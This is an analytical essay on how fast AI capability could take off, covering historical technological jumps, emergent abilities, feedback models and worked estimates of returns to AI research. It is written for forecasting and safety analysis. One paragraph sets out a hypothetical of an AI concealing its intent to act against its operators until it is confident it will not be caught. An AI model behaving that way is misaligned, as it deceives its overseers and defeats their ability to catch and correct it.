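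Christiano offered a test of the comparison. He wrote that if an AI just short of human level were like a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be very useful and takeoff would probably be fast. Today's systems can't yet run a research programme alone, but they already write most of Anthropic's code. They are far more useful than chimpanzees, which counts against the analogy for present methods. Yudkowsky could reply that they still lack deep generality, but to make that reply testable, he would have to name something that only a system with it could do.

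Another version of the argument draws an analogy with human evolution. Evolution built brains that learn, and human learning then produced new abilities far faster than evolution could. Similarly, training might produce an AI that improves itself far faster than training improves it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* replies that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. One such reason is that genes don't carry what an animal has learned, so before language most learning died with the learner. Developers can copy a trained model together with everything it has learned, so they don't face this barrier.

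### When slightly better is worth far more

A technology can improve steadily and still become useful for a given purpose all at once. If a boat's range grows by a mile a year, it can't reach an island 50 miles away until the year its range reaches 50 miles.

AI Impacts doubts that such jumps are common in things people value directly, because people will pay a lot to reach a valuable threshold early. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second and would be a hundred times as useful above 500. Manufacturers will be willing to build the faster gun even if it costs almost a hundred times as much. When it appears, speed jumps, but value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. They released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given explosive effect. Its evidence on cost is weak,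 however.

The argument is weaker when people can't cross a threshold by spending more money. Grace describes how aircraft first beat ships across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. Aircraft got faster every year, but this made no difference to crossing times until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. For military loads, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts this jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump occurred even though a newspaper had offered a large prize for the flight.

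Such a jump can be predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to reach about 7,000 knots early on, many times the speed of 1950s aircraft. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have forecast a leap in crossing speed once rockets could fly that far.

AI research may have a similar threshold in reliability. Suppose an AI does one day of work on a project and people spend ten days approving its steps, so the project takes 11 days. If the AI becomes reliable enough for people to stop approving anything, the project takes one day, so a small gain in reliability makes research eleven times as fast. A company would probably drop the approvals a few at a time, starting with the least risky, which would spread the gain over a longer period. Anyone predicting a jump would have to explain why the company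 would drop them all at once.

The economic argument for smoothness also doesn't cover abilities that nobody is paying for. Yudkowsky's example is the ability of an AI to hide that it wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean, it expects to get caught and does nothing. Once it is very confident of hiding everything, it acts. Its behaviour therefore changes abruptly even though its ability to conceal grows smoothly. This claim about behaviour is precise, but a test of concealment may fail on the systems that conceal well enough to act. Developers would get earlier evidence if they caught weaker systems that overestimated their ability to hide.

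### How rare jumps are

AI Impacts concluded that none of the eleven arguments made a large jump around human-level AI more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it called the question open. At the time, it had confirmed only about five technological jumps equivalent to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

By 2020 the count had risen, with Grace listing fifteen events that clearly put some trend at least ten years ahead, ten of them by more than a century. Twelve of the 38 trends contained a clear jump of a century or more. AI Impacts treats this share as an upper bound because it had looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities* considers 50 technologies and estimates that about four would show a jump of this kind, an estimate its author thinks may be too high.

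Grace estimates that a trend has about one large, clear jump per thousand years, more than she had expected. At this rate, someone who follows 20 independent measures of AI progress for ten years has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one such jump, compared with 1 percent for a single measure. Someone who predicts a jump without naming the measure beforehand is therefore much more likely to appear right.

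The base rate also applies only to jumps worth a century of progress, and much smaller jumps would matter in AI. If training on fixed hardware becomes 2.55 times as fast each year, a jump worth four years of progress would make it 42 times as fast overnight. AI Impacts didn't count jumps of that size, so its low base rate is a good reason to doubt that AI will make a century's progress in a day, but is little evidence about whether it will make a few years' progress in a day.

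Fifteen of Grace's trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be evidence that faster progress will follow.

The count depends on how researchers extrapolate. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships were expected to grow exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the navy's ships had been growing along a curve that rises to infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

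### How a metric can create a threshold

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they called an ability emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Emergence* (2025) notes that they listed 137 examples.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right half the time, independently of the others, answers correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent accuracy per symbol, it succeeds 11 percent of the time; at 90 percent, 35 percent; and at 99 percent, 90 percent. Steady improvement on individual symbols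 therefore looks like a sudden new ability to answer. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used smoother measures, most of the jumps disappeared.

A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's scale. If researchers record only whether the score is above the pass mark, the result jumps from failure to success at one scale, although the model doesn't change abruptly there.

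Later work still finds some jumps. Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted their training text instead of by size, and found that some abilities began to improve only past a certain point, even on smooth measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to call an ability emergent if models with worse predictions lack it and models with better predictions have it. This definition is easy to satisfy because it no longer requires the change to be sudden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several smooth measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. That suggests a real reorganisation, but the models were small, and a change in vocabulary is very different from an ability to do research.

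*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that metrics explain some reported sudden changes but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures, in the errors on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. They do not yet know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

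Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call any ability emergent if developers did not explicitly train for it. Such an ability can still improve gradually. Other researchers attribute the reported jumps to larger models getting better at learning from examples in a prompt and following instructions, in which case one underlying improvement would explain several apparent thresholds.

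A jump created by a harsh metric may still matter for takeoff. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes the task 37 percent of the time, and one that gets 99.9 percent right finishes it 90 percent of the time. A smooth measure of mistakes per step would show no new ability, but a company that needs the finished task would see a large gain. So even if Schaeffer's objection removes a capability threshold, a payoff threshold can remain. The gain would be less abrupt if the agent could notice and correct its own mistakes.

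An ability that appears suddenly on a graph of scale may still take a long time to develop. If it goes from almost absent to almost perfect over a tenfold increase in training compute, the change takes about a year and a half at the recent rate of compute growth.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

AI Impacts was also unconvinced by the intelligence explosion, because positive feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate. It said quantitative models implying very fast growth could change its mind. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) provides a model of when feedback amplifies itself, but does not yet provide measurements showing that it does.

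Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale. Better AI can make later research more productive, and he writes *a* for the strength of this effect. Some of the benefit gets lost because results fail evaluation or never reach the next model, so only a fraction χ survives. Meanwhile research gets harder at a rate σ as capability rises. He combines these in a reproduction number:

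R = χa/σ

The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues express a closely related condition in terms of elasticities.

Suppose *a* is 3, σ is 2, and half of the benefit survives, so R is 0.75. If the company gets better at checking and adopting AI-generated results, so that 80 percent of the benefit survives, R rises to 1.2. The company has then crossed the feedback threshold without a more capable model. This is why Burtsev says that no particular level of intelligence marks the threshold.

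The effect of a small extra improvement grows at a yearly rate λ. For values of R near 1,

λ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the current pace of progress, vσ is the rate at which research gets harder per year, and τ is the delay before an improvement helps to produce the next one. If R is 1.2, research gets harder at a rate of 1 a year and the delay is half a year, λ is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125. The effect takes eight years to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

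Nobody could tell from a benchmark whether R is above or below 1. Suppose a discovery lets research tasks use 1 percent fewer resources than they otherwise would. A year later, that advantage has grown to about 1.13 percent if R is 1.2, or shrunk to about 0.87 percent if R is 0.8. The difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, far too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the pace of progress.

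Fast progress wouldn't prove that a company had crossed the threshold either. If the company doubles its research effort, capability rises twice as fast, but research also gets harder twice as fast, so R stays the same in Burtsev's basic model. A rich company with R at 0.8 can improve faster than a poor one with R at 1.2. Even with unlimited research effort, the time each cycle takes limits how fast amplification can happen. With R at 1.2 and a half-year delay, the effect of an improvement would take at least 2.7 years to grow by a factor of e.

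Differences in generation time weaken the comparison between AI takeoff and a nuclear chain reaction. In a bomb, one generation of neutrons produces the next within about ten billionths of a second, so a multiplication factor slightly above 1 leads almost immediately to an explosion. A generation of AI models takes months, so the same factor could produce slow growth.

Burtsev also simulates several cases over the whole range of capability. He assumes that research gets much harder as AI approaches a fixed limit, and places human-level AI halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80 percent of the way there. The cases differ only in the feedback strength *a*. The highest reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

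| Case | *a* | Highest R | Years to human level | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Whether R crosses 1 is a poor guide to the length of takeoff, which depends on how strong the feedback is over the whole range. In the weak case, R barely exceeds 1 and falls back below it well before human level, yet the transition to superintelligence takes 12 years instead of 72. Even when R never reaches 1, feedback shortens the transition by about 19 years.

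The table also shows how flexible the model is. The same equations allow a transition of 72 years or of less than six months, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Burtsev acknowledges this and presents the cases as illustrations. He set the baseline so that human-level AI without feedback arrives in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts. The limit on capability makes the model even more flexible, because a new kind of AI could move it. A defender could explain a slowdown by saying that the old approach was exhausted, and a later speedup by saying that the limit had moved. To avoid this, someone would have to estimate how quickly research is getting harder independently of the speed of progress.

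Measuring a single company may not show whether a group of companies has a reproduction number above 1. Suppose three companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains 0.3 from each of the other two through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The group has a reproduction number of 1.2, although each company alone is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, companies linked in this way go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, faster than rival blocs that invest more but share less.

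Nothing in the model makes the feedback begin suddenly. In the 2021 exchange Christiano argued that when AI takes over its own improvement, it will at first improve at about the rate people had been achieving, because an AI that could do the work much faster would have taken it over sooner. He guessed that efficiency would be doubling every six months at that point, instead of every year, and would accelerate from there. The argument fails if AI becomes much better at research in one step, or if people abruptly stop supervising it. Anyone who expects the feedback to start with a jump therefore has to argue separately for a capability threshold or a payoff threshold.

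### What an advocate has to state in advance

A threshold claim is testable if its advocate names the variable, the level of the threshold, and what will be different on either side. The entries below are examples of claims specific enough to test, not forecasts.

| Threshold | Variable | Level | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well a model predicts a fixed set of texts | A score chosen before the next model is trained | Performance on a named task is no better than chance | Performance rises sharply, on smooth measures too |
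| Payoff | Share of steps an agent gets right in 100-step projects | 99.9 percent | People check the work before using it | People hand over whole projects unchecked |
| Feedback | Reproduction number over several development cycles | 1 | The benefit of an improvement fades with each cycle | The benefit grows with each cycle |

The level is easiest to justify for a payoff threshold because the task sets it, as the width of the Atlantic set the range aircraft needed to cross it. For a feedback threshold, the theory gives the level, but the variable is hard to measure. For a capability threshold, usually neither the task nor the theory gives the level. Its advocates have to guess it from earlier systems, and can raise the guess each time a new system passes it without a leap. They should also say how far AI could progress without a leap before they would give up the claim.

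## The self-improvement condition worked through with numbers

Testing the broad claim that AI will run away once it starts improving itself requires splitting the feedback into measurable parts. Most attempts start from a model the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

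### The Jones model

In Jones's model, the pace of improvement depends on how much research people do and how good the technology already is. Applied to AI, it reads

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. One percent more effort speeds up improvement by λ percent. If researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, λ is below 1. The exponent φ describes the effect of past discoveries. It is high if they make further discoveries easier, and low or negative if researchers have already taken the easy ones.

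Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R^λ × A^(φ−1). With constant research effort, growth speeds up only if φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there takes ever more research.

AI could be different because better algorithms can supply the effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and growth speeds up if λ + φ is above 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as requiring

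λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The ratio on the left is the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

People can estimate this ratio before AI does any research. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, the return is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. (The natural logarithm, ln, converts yearly multiples into growth rates that can be added and divided.)

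Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the condition with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The return to research is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

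Growth in the explosive case could not actually reach infinity. Ord shows that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Jones's equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. The equation is better suited to testing whether progress will start to accelerate than to forecasting how far it will go.

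Software can also improve quickly even when progress fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling of software takes one month and the return is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Early estimates of the return

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for image recognition was a return of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it was 0.8, for linear programming 1.1, for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) 1.6, and for programs that solve logic puzzles 3.5. Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out some kinds of software progress, so they raised their best guess for AI to between 1 and 4. They then lowered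 it to between 0.5 and 2, because their scenario holds hardware fixed, while the researchers in the historical data always had growing computing power.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made such adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
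| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware with easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which step to dispute. But the steps are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and the threshold. Without the adjustment for capability, which doubles the estimate, the result would be 0.6.

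Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and treating equal ratios within it as equally likely. This puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1, so their estimate of a roughly 60 percent chance that software progress will accelerate follows directly from the bounds they chose.

In their simulation the return also declines as software approaches a ceiling. If it starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, counted in doublings. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, software progress would stop accelerating after a gain of about 46-fold. They still give a 60 percent probability to more than three years of AI progress within one year, partly because they assume full automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. As in Burtsev's simulations, the speed of takeoff depends on more than whether the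 return crosses 1.

### Ho and Whitfill's calculation

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, objected to measuring research effort by counting the papers in a field. Language models depend on ideas from other fields, such as a technique for training deep networks that came from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. So Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure effort directly, using OpenAI's inputs.

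OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing at a rate of about 1.3 a year, and its staff at about 0.85. These are continuous growth rates, equal to multiplying compute by 3.7 and staff by 2.3 each year. Ho and Whitfill took algorithmic efficiency to be growing at 1.1, or threefold a year. To combine the inputs, they weighted each by its share of research spending, about two thirds for compute and one third for staff. The logic is that a company that spends its money well gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each input, in which case an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. The return is then

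1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is just below the threshold, but it applies when compute and labour both grow. In an explosion driven by software alone, only AI labour grows. Ho and Whitfill assumed a Cobb-Douglas function, under which extra labour always helps and there is no ceiling. With compute fixed, only labour's share of the elasticity, one third, remains, so the return falls to about 0.32. If researchers working in parallel don't slow each other down, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 1.6 times as long as the one before. The same adjustment also puts all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates below 1.

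The exact split of spending matters little. Ho and Whitfill thought compute's share could be from 59 to 75 percent, and over that range the return is 0.93 to 0.99 with growing compute and 0.23 to 0.40 with fixed compute. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return would be about 2.0 with growing compute and 0.67 with fixed compute, so the system would accelerate only with growing compute.

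The calculation also leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill thought that staff and compute had probably grown more slowly in academia than in companies. Including academic research would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise the return. They concluded that such data could not settle the question and that researchers should run experiments.

### Adding capability to the loop

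These estimates mostly treat better software as a larger number of AI researchers, though even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to research. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) include capability explicitly in the loop. Two of them explain in a note (METR, 2026) that the work is useful because METR wants to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and so needs to know whether to expect an acceleration.

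In their model, a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by *c* percent, and a one percent rise in capability raises research effort by *e* percent. Better algorithms therefore affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. Past discoveries change it directly by φ percent. In addition, capability rises by *c* percent, which raises effort by *e* × *c* percent, which speeds up improvement by λ × *e* × *c* percent. Growth accelerates without outside help if the total is above 1:

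φ + λ × *e* × *c* > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

[λ/(1 − φ)] × *e* × *c* > 1

The term in brackets is the return to research, as before. The condition is that the product of three quantities must be more than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.6, so the return to research is 1. Let *c* be 6.5 and *e* be 0.1. If efficiency rises by 1 percent, capability rises by 6.5 percent and effort by 0.65 percent, which speeds up improvement by 0.39 percent. Past discoveries add 0.4 percent, for a total of 0.79 percent. This is less than the 1 percent rise in efficiency, so the growth rate falls. If *e* is 0.2 instead, the total is 1.18 percent and the growth rate rises.

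Eth and Davidson's condition is the special case in which *e* × *c* equals 1, because effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues leave *e* and *c* to be measured, but they have to assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute add up to a single quantity of effort, and that all three build on past discoveries in the same way. This assumption lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve.

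### Fifteen percent against nine

To calculate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort has also tripled every year, because the staff of leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. The return is therefore ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The score behaves like a logarithm, so they define capability as the exponential of the score. Across existing models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 is associated with a score about 6.5 points higher, so doubling it adds about 4.5 points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency is as good as doubling compute, *c* is also 6.5. The choice of units doesn't affect the result, because any change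 that made *c* larger would make *e* smaller by the same factor.

The condition becomes 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* has to be above about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

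Nobody has measured that effect. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its engineers estimated AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point.

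Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The product of the three terms is about 0.56, which falls short even though they think the fourfold figure for uplift is very likely an overestimate. They are less generous about the other two terms, so their conclusion may be less cautious than it looks.

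### When the verdict reverses

The paper also lists a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year for the whole process of training a model. It comes from an essay Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho gives an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold and says his best guess could easily change. Earlier estimates, mostly for the main training run, have error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Much recent progress has happened after the main run, and companies publish little about the compute they use there.

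Cunningham and colleagues don't test their conclusion against this estimate, but it is easy to do with their condition. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and everything else stays the same, the return to research rises from 1 to ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15 percent per point to about 7 percent. The inferred 9 percent is then above the threshold, which reverses their conclusion.

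The uplift is just as uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the uplift is twofold over 16 points, it is about 4 percent per point. That is below both thresholds, so the original verdict holds whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year.

The table gives the product of the three terms for other combinations of values, with research effort still tripling every year. These figures are not in the paper; they come from putting those values into its condition. A product above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

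| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 2-fold | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 4-fold | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.01 |

With fourfold uplift, the conclusion changes once algorithms improve more than about sevenfold a year. With twofold uplift, algorithms would have to improve about fiftyfold a year to change it. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, uplift would have to reach about twelvefold.

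The ECI scores are a rough check on how fast algorithms are improving. Scores rise 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute or efficiency. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, scores should rise by about 17 points a year with threefold algorithmic progress and about 25 with tenfold. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, which fits threefold better. But Ho thinks that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If compute didn't grow at all, threefold progress would add only 7 points a year and tenfold about 15, so tenfold would fit better. We can't use the scores to choose between the two rates until companies publish how much compute they used.

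The reversal also depends on combining a recent estimate of algorithmic progress with an older estimate of the growth in effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5 percent of a company's research spending and kept growing at that pace, while the other inputs still tripled yearly, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Even with tenfold algorithmic progress and fourfold uplift, the product would then be about 0.86, and the original conclusion would hold.

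The reversal means that the published calibration can't rule out acceleration, because one estimate cited in the same paper is enough to change the answer. It isn't good evidence that acceleration has begun. Working through the numbers is still an improvement on the broad claim, since people who disagree about runaway progress can now say which numbers they dispute.

### Where the calculation is weakest

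The fourfold uplift is the engineers' own estimate, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. The starting point is also uncertain, since an influential 2025 study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. If engineers were 20 percent less productive with AI at the start of the period and four times as productive at the end, the gain would be fivefold, or 10 percent per point.

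The calibration also combines the uplift the engineers reported for Mythos Preview with the 16-point figure for Opus 4.8. The inferred effect would be about 12 percent per point if Mythos Preview was 12 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7 percent if it was 20 points above. In the second case, even tenfold algorithmic progress would not quite reverse the conclusion.

A bigger problem is that research effort includes compute as well as labour, so uplift on engineers' tasks does not measure its growth. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on research tends to be smaller, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research spending is also a third, fourfold labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold under the Cobb-Douglas assumption. Research effort then grows by about 3 percent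 per ECI point, and the product is 0.39 even with tenfold algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill made the same adjustment for fixed compute, and it is probably the best reason to accept the original conclusion.

The paper also suggests estimating *e* without asking anyone about uplift, by measuring how many extra copies of a model are equivalent to a slightly better model. Existing estimates imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more copies. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on research effort. For the effect to reach 15 percent per point, the share would have to be at least 50 percent if a point is equivalent to 30 percent more copies, and 100 percent if it is equivalent to only 15 percent more. Companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. At a share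 of 10 percent, the effect would be 1.5 to 3 percent per point. That supports the original verdict, although the estimates behind the 15 to 30 percent range are from 2023 and combine studies of different models and tasks.

The 9 percent figure may understate the current effect, because it is an average over 16 points and the condition depends on the next one. Suppose uplift grew from nothing to twofold over the first 12 points and then from twofold to fourfold over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent per point, but the recent effect would be 17 percent, above the original threshold of 15. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Regular measurements of uplift would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the total.

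The balanced-growth assumption can mislead during an acceleration, when the condition matters most. The ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in effort equals the return to research only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. Suppose the true return is 1 and effort, which had tripled every year, begins to grow ninefold a year. Efficiency will still triple at first, so the measured ratio will be 0.5 and the threshold will appear to rise from 15 to 31 percent per point. The measured return could therefore fall in the early months of a real acceleration, and a company that relied on it might conclude that the danger had receded.

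A gain in algorithmic efficiency may also not be as good as the same gain in compute, since many past gains depended on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates from Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If only the slower rate continued once companies stopped enlarging their training runs, the return to research would be about 0.37 and the threshold about 42 percent per point.

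Ho accepts both corrections. Tenfold progress should raise earlier estimates of the return several-fold, but he thinks those estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, he came to think a software explosion was less likely. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15 percent, near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10 to 40 percent for a similar event.

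### What the more realistic versions allow

So far the condition has assumed that capability is a single quantity and that the elasticities are constant. It then makes strong predictions: algorithms, AI systems and their economic effects should all improve faster and faster if the product is above 1, and progress should slow if it is below 1, unless outside inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues then relax these assumptions, and each change makes the model more realistic but also compatible with more outcomes.

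This version of the model divides capability into a narrow kind, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which produces economic value. Only the narrow kind is part of the feedback loop. Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep improving it fast enough. Suppose the total feedback through narrow capability is 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so algorithms accelerate. If each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency also weakens the link to broad capability by 0.3 percent, the figure for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is too low for it to accelerate. Flat economic output would have been evidence against the simpler model, but it is compatible with this one.

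The division is plausible. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI learns most easily where it can check its answers. But Cunningham and colleagues also think that progress on narrow tasks might eventually spread, for example if a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way of learning. Unless someone says how soon this should happen, observing that progress has or hasn't spread wouldn't refute the model.

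Cunningham and colleagues also show how acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the overall gain is 1.98 times, and no further improvement can bring it to 2. At first, a one percent improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by half a percent, but after the hundredfold improvement it adds only a hundredth of a percent. They call the result a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

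If the model includes growth spurts, a year of acceleration no longer implies another, and a slowdown doesn't show that the feedback was weak. Someone who believed the feedback was strong could describe every slowdown as the end of one spurt and wait for the next.

Another extension adds the revenue that more capable AI earns, which pays for more compute and data. Acceleration then requires the software loop and the economic loops to add up to more than 1, so a software product of 0.56 no longer rules it out. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated the economic loops and expect them to be slower, but a crude calculation suggests these loops could still matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. If revenue tripled while scores rose by 16 points, each point would bring in about 7 percent more. If all of that growth came from better models,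 and companies increased their spending on training compute in proportion, this loop would add about 0.45 and bring the total to 1.01. That is certainly too generous, because revenue also grows as more people take up existing models. But the total would be close enough to 1 that nobody could use the software figure alone to predict whether AI progress as a whole will accelerate.

The complete condition for the economic version needs five more elasticities, and companies have published almost no data that would determine their values. Without that data, someone can choose values that fit almost any record of progress. This flexibility, in the sense used earlier, comes from adding true details to the model. The simpler model is easier to refute partly because it omits them.

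An extension reduces testability less if someone measures its extra quantity in advance. If a company finds that the process AI is improving uses half its training compute, the model predicts that the gain from this source can't exceed a factor of two. A threefold gain with the other process unchanged would refute that prediction. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Companies can compare these gains now. If AI helped just as much with new designs, this reason for expecting a short spurt would no longer hold.

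## Experiments and measurements that test a mechanism

A company could test within a few months whether AI helps less with new model designs, because it is clear what to compare and which gain should be larger. Most claims about takeoff need some work before anyone can test them this way. Their advocates have to name the scarce input, stock or critical level, give its unit, and explain how it acts. They then have to find an observation for which rival models make different predictions, decide beforehand what would count against the claim, and test the claim on past data.

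### From a slogan to a test

The claim that experiment compute will limit automated AI research leaves all of these steps open. "Experiment compute" could mean all of a company's research compute outside its final training runs, or only the compute used for experiments nearly as large as those runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and they note that it is unclear what made up the other 90 percent. Suppose the claim is about all of that 90 percent, which a company can count and reassign.

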